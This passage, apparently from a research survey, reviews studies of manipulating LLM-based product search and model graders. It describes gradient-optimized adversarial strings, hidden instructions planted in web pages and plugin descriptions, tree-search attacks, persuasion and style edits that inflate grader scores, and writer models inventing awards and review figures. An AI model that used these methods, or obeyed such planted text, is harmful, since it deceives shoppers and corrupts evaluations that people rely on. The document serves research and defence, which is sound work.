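The rewrites mostly kept the facts. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one optimized instruction with the original listings and scored them for faithfulness. The average was 91.1 out of 100, and no score was below 77. The lower scores reflected ordinary sales talk, such as calling a flip-flop comfortable and stylish. The volunteers checked rewrites from only one of the fifteen instructions. The insole listing came from a different instruction, and it adds a claim of less impact on the "knees, and lower back", while the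 original, as printed in the paper, mentions only shock absorption and cushioning.

The readers were also prompted to move manipulative descriptions down and list them as questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested this with a loop that explicitly optimized for ranking high without being flagged. One run began with an instruction to use extreme superlatives and guarantees, and at first every reader flagged every listing. By the end, the instruction had shifted towards neutral, careful prose, and each reader flagged fewer than 8% of listings. With GPT-5, the average effect went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

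The researchers conclude that the gains came from better content, not manipulation. The experiment supports this for exaggerated language, which the readers could recognize in the text. It is weaker evidence about false claims made in a sober tone, because a reader model cannot check a product's properties from its description, and the faithfulness panel did not examine these rewrites.

### Fitting a text to one list of rivals

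*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects. Its system, CORE, gives the writer the user's request, the ten competing products and the desired ranking. The writer drafts an argument for that ranking and adds it to the end of the target product's text. The reader then ranks the products, and an optimizer model compares the result with the desired ranking. Until the two are similar enough or the budget runs out, the optimizer revises the argument and the reader ranks the products again.

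CORE's argument takes one of two forms. The *reasoning* version works through the comparison as a careful shopper might, on the theory that a model will follow a line of thought that resembles its own. The *review* version recasts the argument as a customer's experience, with phrases such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives". (CORE also has a version that uses gradients from an open model to find a string of characters, but it worked much less well.)

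Jin and colleagues collected 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories, along with ten search results for each product, and always promoted the last result on each list. Without CORE, the four readers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3) never moved that result into the top five. With the better of CORE's two forms, the readers on average ranked it first in 80.3% of trials, in the top three in 86.6%, and in the top five in 91.4%.

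The results for home and kitchen products show how little the choice of form mattered:

| Reader | Top-1 rate with reasoning | Top-1 rate with a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok 3 | 77.0% | 78.5% |

A product that climbs from last to first gains nine places, while the best optimized instruction in E-GEO gained less than a third of a place. The writing tasks were very different. CORE's writer had access to the request and the rival products, and tuned a separate text for each list. It tested its drafts on the same model that would judge the result, and in the main experiment that model also wrote and optimized the text. E-GEO's writer had to follow one instruction for every product without seeing the request or the rivals, and the models reading the listings were told to penalize manipulation. CORE therefore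 shows how far a text can move a product when it is tailored to a particular request, set of rivals and judge. E-GEO is closer to what a seller can expect from a general-purpose listing.

CORE's main limitation is its fixed list. On a live engine, the request, the competing products and their order can all change, and an argument that compares the coffee machine with nine particular machines may become less persuasive when three of them are no longer listed.

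Starting from last place also leaves a product the most room to climb, so the figures don't show what CORE would do for a product in the middle of the list. The zero baseline suggests that the readers mostly kept the order they received, in line with the strong position effects in earlier experiments. The added argument may also have benefited from coming at the end of the last product's text, after all the rivals. Jin and colleagues would have had to promote products from other positions to separate this effect from that of the wording.

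The more basic problem with the review version is that the writer model has never bought anything. Even if a review describes every feature correctly, the purchase and the comparison at home are invented evidence. Jin and colleagues measured fluency using *perplexity*, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model. Reviews scored around 30, close to ordinary product text, while the character strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000. These scores mean that a filter for strange text would catch the strings but probably miss the reviews, not that the reviews are true.

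### What the search requires

Liu and Xu's system, FeatGEO, searches over a page's features instead of directly over its wording. It describes a page by 13 settings, such as its length and how many statistics, quotations and headings it has. A model writes a new page for each combination of settings, and a reader model answers questions with that page among its sources. The search keeps the combinations that score best on citations and quality, then mixes and varies them for the next round. FeatGEO raised visibility by about 5 to 6.5 points on three reader models, for instance from 13.3 to 18.3 with GPT-4o-mini.

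The pages were advertisements, and the prompt asked for impressive statistics and authentic-sounding quotations about the brand. One page on the French Revolution promotes a "HistoryQuest Academy" and claims that 90% of its participants feel more empowered to discuss history. A model had suggested the brand, as the prompts instructed, so the figure did not come from real participants. When Liu and Xu tested the settings one at a time, statistics and cited sources contributed most to visibility. A language model scored the pages' quality on traits such as fluency and credibility, so a convincing fabrication could raise both the visibility and quality scores.

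All four systems can run on query access alone, though they use it differently.

| System | What the search revises | Scale | Check on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGEO | Rules, then a small writer model | 1,667 to 10,000 training questions per subject area | Key points kept and not contradicted |
| E-GEO | The rewriting instruction | About 48,000 rankings per starting instruction | Human ratings of 100 rewrites |
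| CORE | Text added to one listing | Repeated rankings for each list | Fluency score, which does not test facts |
| FeatGEO | 13 settings for a page | 366 model calls per question | A model's quality ratings |

The figure for E-GEO comes from its settings. In each of 20 rounds, four readers rank 100 practice listings and 500 validation listings. That takes many calls, but the seller makes them only once. Applying the finished instruction to another listing takes one call to the writer model.

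CORE and FeatGEO have to run a new search for each question. For FeatGEO, each search took about 29 minutes and used roughly a million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens. That would cost about $2.80 per question at the prices Wu and colleagues give for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than the one Liu and Xu used.

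## Optimized strings and planted instructions in product pages

A seller who has a copy of the reader model doesn't need a writer model. An algorithm can use the reader model's internals to choose the text one token at a time, and the result need not make sense to a person. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) first demonstrated this on product recommendations, using a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines.

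### An expensive machine at the top of an affordable list

The reader model was Llama-2, which anyone can download. Its prompt included an instruction to return a ranked list of products, along with listings for ten coffee machines and a user's request for an affordable one. Each listing gave details such as price, capacity and customer rating. The researchers added a strategic text sequence to one field of a single listing.

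They chose to promote the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The catalogue also had a French press for $29 and a single-serve machine for $59, and the model almost never listed the ColdBrew Master. The researchers wanted the answer to begin with its name, so they looked for a string that would minimize this loss:

loss = −log P("1. ColdBrew Master" | prompt)

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a phrase's tokens gives the probability of the phrase. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model begins its list with the ColdBrew Master, so it falls towards zero as that opening becomes certain. A probability of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9, and 90% gives 0.1. The formula covers only the first few words of the answer, but that is enough to put the product first, and the model continues from there.

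Trying every possible string would take far too long. The researchers used *greedy coordinate gradient* search, which others had developed to get past models' safety training. It works roughly as follows:

1. Fill the string with placeholder tokens, such as asterisks.
2. Compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
3. Shortlist the most promising replacements and test some of them in the model, since the gradient is only an approximation.
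4. Keep the best string and repeat.

*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reran the method with strings of 30 tokens. In each round, it shortlisted 256 replacements for every position, tested 20 of the resulting strings and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first place within 100 rounds of the search. After 2,000 rounds, the researchers had the model answer 200 times, and the machine usually came first. In one answer they print, the model calls it "relatively inexpensive" and ranks a $349 machine third. The search had optimized only the opening of the list. The model added the justification about price itself, although the prices in its prompt contradicted it.

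They also promoted the QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that had usually ranked second and never first. It reached the top after about 1,000 rounds and stayed there for the rest of the search.

These results depended on the order of the products. When the researchers shuffled the catalogue, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in about 40% of 200 trials, made no difference in about 60% and lowered it in a tiny fraction. In most of the trials where it made no difference, the model probably left the machine out with or without the string. For the QuickBrew Express, the string lowered the rank about as often as it improved it. The researchers then reshuffled the products in every round of the search, so that a string had to work in many orders. The new strings improved both machines' ranks considerably more often and rarely lowered them.

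The experiment covered two products and one reader model, and the search for the string needed that model's weights. A seller whose customers use a closed model would have to tune the string on an open one and hope that it also works on the closed one.

### Why the strings look like gibberish, and how to make them readable

The search selects tokens only by their effect on the loss. Few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary continue a sentence naturally, and the one that lowers the loss most is rarely among them. The string for the ColdBrew Master mixes fragments of English and German with stray punctuation. A shopper would notice it, and a filter that measures perplexity would flag it. In Tang and colleagues' tests, such strings had an average perplexity of 2,449 when tuned on Llama 3.1 8B and 142,747 when tuned on Vicuna 7B. Promotional text written by a language model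 scored between 14 and 35 on the same product data.

Tang and colleagues designed StealthRank to produce less conspicuous strings. Its search minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

total = 50 × ranking loss + 1 × fluency loss + 5 × penalty for restricted words

The ranking loss is essentially the one above. The fluency loss is high when a token is unlikely given the text before it. The penalty applies to words that a keyword filter might look for, such as "top" and "recommend". StealthRank gives every possible token at every position a score and adjusts all the scores gradually, instead of swapping tokens. It adds random noise to help the search escape poor solutions. After 2,000 steps, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

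With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, StealthRank brought products to an average rank of 1.46 in a list of ten, compared with 3.50 for the older strings. Its strings had a perplexity of 76. However, 43% of them contained a restricted word, compared with 3% of the older strings, which are gibberish and so rarely include one.

In a smaller test on coffee machines, the researchers varied the weights. With a heavy weight on fluency and no penalty for restricted words, the average place was 1.1, and 88% of the strings that reached first place contained such a word. The standard weights cut this share to 6% and worsened the average place only slightly, to 1.2. A very heavy penalty worsened it further, to 1.8, and made the text much less natural.

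A perplexity of 76 is still high, and the example strings are in broken English. They are also fragile. In one case, changing a single token took a coffee machine from first place to not being mentioned.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, produced strings closer to ordinary prose by building them one token at a time, from left to right. For each new token, their method uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates, then calculates how each would affect the ranking and the readability. It gives readability more weight where the model assigns high probability to only a few tokens, because an odd choice would stand out there, and gives the ranking more weight where many words would fit.

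Their results suggest that rank and naturalness do not always conflict. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full method gave products an average place of 3.69, where 5.5 would mean no effect. Optimizing for rank alone produced far less readable text and a worse average place, 5.01. The researchers suggest that without the readability goal, the shortlist changed so much from step to step that the search had trouble converging.

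The two goals did conflict in some cases. Some strings were fluent descriptions but had no effect on the ranking. Others converged on stock phrases such as "stainless steel body", which a shop could detect by looking for the same wording in unrelated listings.

One readable string put a book first by stating that it had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. The algorithm was searching for plausible words that would raise the book's rank, and it produced this false claim without being told to make up an award. A filter for strange text would not catch it.

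Xing and colleagues also took strings tuned on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model. The products' average rank was 5.76, compared with 5.95 for StealthRank. Neither is better than the 5.5 expected with no string, though the researchers say the strings "retain *partial* effectiveness" because they did slightly better than StealthRank.

### Instructions in ordinary language

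A planted instruction requires no access to the model's internals. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested planted instructions on two live services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They set up 50 pages for invented cameras, books and news sites on their own website, then asked the services for recommendations. Some pages included an instruction to mention only that page's product and not reveal the instruction. It was in white type at font size 1, so human visitors could not see it.

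On Bing Copilot, the message raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, while real cameras from Nikon and Fujifilm stayed at 57.9%. An unknown product could be recommended about as often as famous brands, but it did not displace them, because the engine can recommend several cameras in one answer. When only invented cameras competed, the one with the message became 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable rival.

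The test queries named the researchers' website, because its pages would not otherwise have appeared in the results. Few real shoppers would do that. To check whether this mattered, the researchers used two real pages about their laboratory that already ranked in the top five search results for the lab's name. They added a footnote to the lab's GitHub page saying the page was the only reliable source about their work. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the lab's main website, even though it was the top result in ordinary search.

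The same method worked on *plugins*, which are outside tools that a chatbot can call. Each provider writes a description of its plugin, and the model uses these descriptions to choose which plugin to call. Manipulating the description made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as its competitors, and some plugins that had never been chosen were then chosen more than 90% of the time. Users usually can't see why the model picked a plugin, so they would have no reason to suspect manipulation.

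Some of the successful texts contained no instruction, so a defence that blocks only commands would miss them. On the search engines, commands worked best, but greeting the model by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. For plugins, wildly exaggerated claims had an effect, but moderate praise had none. Echoing the user's request also helped. When the user asked for the best camera and the page said that its product was the best camera to buy, that product was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise.

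A planted message can also work from a page other than the seller's own. Nestaas and colleagues put one on an unrelated page, telling the model to cite only an invented newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95 to 100% for messages on the promoted page, and it worked best when the unrelated page came last in the results. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that carried the message. A seller who used this method could plausibly deny involvement.

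The researchers reported their findings in March 2024, and Microsoft then added protections to Bing. The figures therefore describe services as they were at the time.

### When several sellers plant instructions

If one coffee machine's maker gains from a planted instruction, its rivals have a reason to plant their own. Nestaas and colleagues tested this with four competing products, varying how many of their pages carried an instruction. They found a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each seller did better by planting an instruction whatever the others did, but all the products were recommended less often when every seller planted one than when none did.

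In Puerto and colleagues' experiment, competition reduced the average gain from rewriting to zero but no further, because the number of places in a list is fixed. The number of recommendations isn't fixed, because a model can decline to recommend anything. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often did so when given several messages at once. These refusals also weaken the dilemma, since a seller gains nothing by adding a message that leads the model to recommend nobody.

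The plugin tests followed a similar pattern. By default, Claude 3 Opus chose a neutral plugin that offered news from many sources, but a single manipulated description was enough to change its choice. When several plugins had manipulated descriptions, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so developers of the other plugins always had a reason to manipulate their descriptions, but it selected each of those plugins less often as more developers did so.

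### Letting a model search for the message

Nestaas and colleagues used simple messages and did not look for the strongest one. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used a language model to search for stronger ones. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and tried to promote whichever product a reader model ranked lowest.

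Their method is a *tree search*. The attacking model starts with a few messages and writes several variations of each, after reasoning about how the earlier versions did. The reader model answers twice with each variation in place. The search keeps the variations that rank the product highest, branches from those, and stops when the product is at or near the top. The search needs only query access, like the loops in the previous section, but its text can be a command as well as a sales pitch.

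| Reader model | Average gain in ranking score (maximum score 8) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

One point equals one place in the list. The Sonar result comes from a harder test, because the researchers did not tune any messages on that model. They took the messages tuned on GPT-4 Turbo, repeated each one 15 times on a copy of the product's page, put the copies online and gave Sonar the links. Despite any processing Perplexity applied to the pages, the messages raised products by almost three places. The test did not measure retrieval, because Sonar did not have to find the pages.

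GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is surprising given another experiment in the same paper. The researchers swapped brand names between pages to see whether a model's ranking followed the name or the page. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking mostly followed the name and depended little on the page's text. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears, which would explain how a model can give little weight to a page's facts and still act on a command in it.

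### The same products under one test

The figures so far come from different products, prompts and models. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Aggarwal and colleagues' query set GEO-bench, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. It has 729 products and other items to promote, one ranking prompt, and ten shuffled orders for every list. Xiyang Hu, a co-author, also worked on StealthRank and on Xing and colleagues' method, so the benchmark partly retests its own authors' work.

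The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which the researchers tuned all the strings. It converts the average gains into places in a list of ten. The last column divides the perplexity of the edited description by that of the original, so a value below 1 means the edit made the text more predictable.

| Method | Places gained | Targets moved to first place | Perplexity relative to the original |
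|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings | 0.1 | 0% | 9.0 |
| Xing and colleagues' strings | 0.2 | 6% | 1.6 |
| StealthRank | 0.3 | 10% | 4.3 |
| Persuasive text from a single request | 0.5 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 22% | 0.4 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 24% | 0.8 |

The three methods with the deepest access to the model did worst. The likely reason is that their searches had used different ranking prompts from the one in the test. A gradient search fits a string very closely to the exact text around it, and a seller who has a model's weights would still not normally know what instructions a shop gives that model. Tree search had an advantage here, because it could query the system with the real prompt. The single-request text and the rewrite had no such help and still beat the strings. (The first row rests on only 30 products, because the original software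 did not produce valid strings for the rest.)

Nimase and colleagues also told the attacking model in the tree search to avoid promotional words, but the text it wrote reads like product copy. In one example, the product "outshines the competition". The strongest method in the table can therefore produce text close to an ordinary sales pitch, except that a model has tested it on its reader.

The benchmark also shows that a reported gain can depend heavily on the test setup. Nimase and colleagues rescored strings that StealthRank's own software had produced and scored, this time under the shared conditions. The average gain fell from 25% of the possible climb to 5%, and from 43% to 3% on the data that includes the coffee machines. The original software had used a prompt format meant for an older version of Llama, and had listed the products and worded the query differently. The researchers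 did not test these differences one by one, so the cause of the drop is unknown. In earlier tests by Xing and colleagues on coffee machines with Llama 3.1 8B, StealthRank's average place was also far worse than reported, at 7.34 compared with the 1.8 that Tang and colleagues had found. Adding nothing gave a better average place than 7.34.

### What still works on 2026 models

Some newer models are much harder to steer with planted instructions, but false claims in ordinary prose still move products and businesses up their rankings.

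Two recent studies measured how often planted instructions succeed against *agents*, models that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. In *INFUSE* (2026), the instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so resistance did not simply increase with a model's size or capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the differences depended more on the model's family and training than on its capability.

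A 0.5% success rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But both studies looked at whether agents carried out harmful or unwanted actions, not at which products they recommended.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested recommendations with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as readers. They asked the models for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in real cities and saved the web pages the models found. They then chose a business that was missing from the answer (or, in one case, ranked last) and edited one page that mentioned it. Sonnet 5 wrote the edits, saw how the reader ranked the business and tried again, up to 20 times. The other pages and their order stayed the same.

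The researchers tried 23 techniques on two of the questions, then the eight most successful on two more. The chosen business came first in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 repetitions with the unedited pages. When the researchers gave each winning edit to the same reader ten more times, the business came first again in 94% of repetitions with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

Some techniques inserted instructions, and others inserted plain claims, such as a sentence or a list that ranked the business first. The table compares them on the two questions that covered all 23 techniques. Each score is based on the best rank reached in 20 attempts. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the business reached first place or, if it was not on the list at first, at least second place.

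| Type of text and location | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the visible text | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Instructions in the visible text | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Claims in link titles or image descriptions | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Instructions in link titles or image descriptions | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Each figure comes from four to six trials, but the gap between claims and instructions is wide, especially for Sonnet. In Nestaas and colleagues' tests on search engines two years earlier, instructions had been the most effective option. Sonnet sometimes identified the instructions as embedded commands and named the page they came from. It did not consistently treat the claims as manipulation, since a web page that ranks tour operators looks much the same whether or not its ranking is honest.

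In one run, the writer model was promoting a wildlife tour operator and could edit only the link titles and image descriptions on the operator's website, which visitors would hardly notice. General praise earned the operator just an honourable mention. The writer then saw that the leading rival was backed by specific figures from a review platform, so it invented similar figures for the operator, including a slightly higher number of reviews. The operator rose to second place, described in the answer as one that "markets itself as top-rated". When the writer put the claim in many more links, the operator dropped off the list again. After the writer went back to using it sparingly, the operator came first, and the answer presented the invented figures as fact.

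Success rates also rose with more attempts. In the runs with all 23 techniques, no first attempt put a business at the top of Sonnet's list, but 26% of trials succeeded within 20 attempts. For Haiku, the share rose from 13% to 61%. The researchers did not test a writer that made 20 attempts without feedback, so some of this increase may come from having more chances rather than from the feedback.

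The study covers eight combinations of question and model, with all models from one company, and the edited page was always among those the reader received. The writer was also allowed to lie, and Caville and colleagues did not test whether true claims, chosen and placed with the same care, would have helped the same businesses as much.

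## Persuasive rewriting aimed at model graders

Grading is a cleaner test of persuasive wording than shopping. A shopping experiment can show that wording changed a model's choice, but not that the new choice is wrong, because nobody can say exactly how coffee machines, for example, should be ranked. In grading, a sentence that praises the grader does not fix an error in a mathematics solution, so adding one should leave the score unchanged. Any increase is a mistake, and its size shows how far wording alone can move the model.

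Researchers use model graders to rank chatbots, and developers use their verdicts to train new models. Schools, employers and academic conferences have also begun to use them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known grading prompt, which gives the model a question and two answers and asks which is better. The prompt tells the model to ignore the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them, presumably because its writers expected these things to affect the verdict.

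A good grader should change its judgment in response to evidence and logic, but not rhetoric. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, distinguish persuasive language, a style that uses rhetorical devices to influence the reader, from convincing someone with evidence and logic. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in models that support legal decisions, which should be open to a compelling argument without being overly impressionable. Whether a model strikes this balance can be checked against agreed answers for mathematics problems, but not for hard legal questions.

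### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with a deliberate error in the calculation, the logic or the notation, and people checked the results. Fourteen model graders then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language.

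The researchers used seven persuasion techniques. The table covers four of the graders (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), which gives 24 combinations of grader and benchmark for each technique. The last column averages the published score changes over all 24, including decreases.

| Technique | What the added text does | Cases where the score rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
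| Consistency | Claims that the grader has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the grader to reward the writer's effort | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Tells the grader that its own values fit the solution | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
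| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

All 14 graders raised some of their scores. The largest increase among these four was 8.0%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Most changes were much smaller. Hwang and colleagues report an average increase of 3.55% for consistency, but they count only the cases where the score rose. Across all seven techniques and all cases in the table, the average change was about 1%, or roughly 0.04 points on the five-point scale.

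GPT-4o often gave solutions lower scores when persuasive language was added. Its scores rose in only 14 of 42 cases, and claiming that most people agreed lowered them on every benchmark, by 2.6% to 6.5%. The graders' ordinary errors may matter more than the persuasion. Without any persuasive language, GPT-3.5 scored the incorrect solutions around 4 out of 5, and GPT-4o scored them around 3. A solution with one mistake may deserve some of those points, so the experiment measures the error caused by persuasion more reliably than the error in the original score.

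Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The smallest Llama model and GPT-3.5 were among the easiest to influence, but persuasion worked more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on Llama 3.1 8B, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini.

Combining techniques had a much larger effect on Qwen 2.5 14B, the only grader the researchers tested this way. Appeals to consistency raised the scores it gave by an average of 2.4% across the six benchmarks, and adding an appeal to identity brought the increase to 7.8%. The same model also compared pairs of solutions. Adding an appeal to consistency to one side raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Almost all of this gain came from ties, since the other side's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%.

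The researchers warned Qwen to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This weakened appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

The researchers compared each persuasive version with the untouched solution, not with one that had a neutral sentence added. Adding any text might therefore have caused some of the smaller changes.

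### Ordinary explanations can be enough

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) included such controls and tested newer models in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 graders an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer the same and varied the accompanying explanation. Some explanations were plain justifications, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

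The graders rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain justification and 29.9% of those with deliberate persuasion. On average, the persuasion techniques added nothing beyond the effect of a plain justification. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the text sounded did not correlate with how much it misled the graders.

Explanations that supported the specific answer caused the shift. Generic filler made the graders slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it.

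The plain justifications also helped correct answers, and the graders' rejections of these fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to tell whether the graders had become worse at recognizing errors or just more willing to accept answers:

discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

strictness = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

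The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Applied to the average rates above, the formulas put discrimination at 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' own calculations for each grader also show a clear fall in strictness and no clear change in discrimination. Explanations mainly made graders more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, rather than less able to tell the two apart.

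Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the graders accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so anyone who checks only overall accuracy can miss the problem. The graders' leniency also gives a person who submits a wrong answer good reason to attach an explanation, even a sincere one.

Two of the newer graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when these came with explanations, but explanations swayed Luna on a second set of images. Even on easy questions, which the graders answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

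Telling graders to judge conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and telling them to solve the question first raised it by 13%. The effect varied widely between models. For example, the conservative instruction helped one model by 22.7 percentage points and slightly hurt another.

### Learning which style a grader rewards

Those two experiments used text written in advance. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) instead used a system that learns from each grader's scores. It starts with a chatbot's answer and chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as padding the text, making the tone more cheerful, or adding bold type or an emoji. A small writer model makes the edit, the grader scores the result, and the system uses the change in score to choose the next edit.

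The choice of edit is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins has to divide them between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better but that the gambler has hardly tried. The system's algorithm settles this by giving each edit a score:

score of an edit = predicted gain + bonus for uncertainty

As an illustration, suppose emojis have gained an average of about 0.4 points over many trials, which have shrunk their bonus to 0.1. Headings gained 0.2 points in their only trial and still have a bonus of 0.5. The algorithm tries headings next because their gain and bonus add up to 0.7, compared with 0.5 for emojis. Each trial shrinks the bonus for headings, so the algorithm returns to emojis if headings do poorly. The problem is "contextual" because the prediction also depends on the question and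 the current answer, so the algorithm can learn that an edit suits some texts better than others.

With 25 rounds for each answer, the system raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the grader. The five graders were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. Planted instructions raised scores by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but with only one attempt each.

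Yang and colleagues also compared the system with simpler ones. The table shows the average gain in points on factual questions from two chatbot benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for fluency and clarity | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| The same kind of rewrite, repeated | 1.86 | 3.02 |
| Style edits chosen at random | 2.73 | 3.70 |
| Style edits chosen by the bandit algorithm | 2.85 | 3.82 |

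A single rewrite achieved about half of the full gain, and random edits achieved nearly all of it. The learning therefore matters much less than trying varied edits and keeping the best result. Choosing the highest of many scores may also exaggerate the gain, because a grader can give the same text different scores.

Some of the edits change more than style, although the researchers describe them as preserving the answer's meaning. The "authority" edit adds a citation to a book that does not exist, and the "bandwagon" edit claims that most previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. When GPT-5 rated how well each edit preserved meaning, with 1 as a perfect match, padding scored 1.00 and the invented citation 0.72. The study therefore isolates the effect of style only for edits such as padding and formatting.

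Another of their tests suggests that presentation did account for most of the gain. On AlpacaEval, the original answers averaged 6.35 points and the edited ones 8.55. After a model stripped the stylistic elements from both, the averages were 6.29 and 6.67. A statistical correction for features such as length and headings had almost no effect, so the graders were responding to more than those features.

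Nearly all the graders favoured longer answers and italics, but they differed on much else. For example, Gemini and Qwen favoured special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 marked them down.

A writer model can get a higher score without making a text longer, despite graders' preference for length. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts. The models shortened the longer texts by 5% to 37% on average, and model ratings of persuasiveness and coherence generally rose. Some of those texts may really have improved, so a higher score for an essay is weaker evidence of grader error than a higher score for a wrong calculation.

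### Training a writer on a grader's scores

A search like this produces one improved text. Training can instead build a grader's preferences into the writer model, for example through *reinforcement learning*, the reward-based method used in the last stage of AutoGEO Mini's training. If the reward is a grader's score, the model learns to write text that the grader scores highly.

Developers routinely optimize writing for model graders, with no intention to deceive. *R2-Write* (2026) trains a model for open-ended writing by having a grader compare each text with a high-quality reference. The text earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and a second reward covers how the model revises its drafts. The aim is better writing, but the comparison reward doesn't distinguish a better text from one that merely appeals to the grader.

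In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit a grader that scored answers from 1 to 10. They trained one model to write instructions for a second model, which wrote the answers. The instructions raised the average score by 0.64, 0.35 or 0.16 points, depending on the second model used. Fixed tricks, such as an invented citation or a claim of popular support, changed the averages by about 0.1 points or less. The tests used open-ended questions, so some of the gain may reflect better answers.

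Unintended side effects can be easier to recognize as errors. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate human conversation, using a small language model as the grader. The trained models produced very long replies, repeated recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters stopped some of these behaviors, but a length-based reward led to others. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training.

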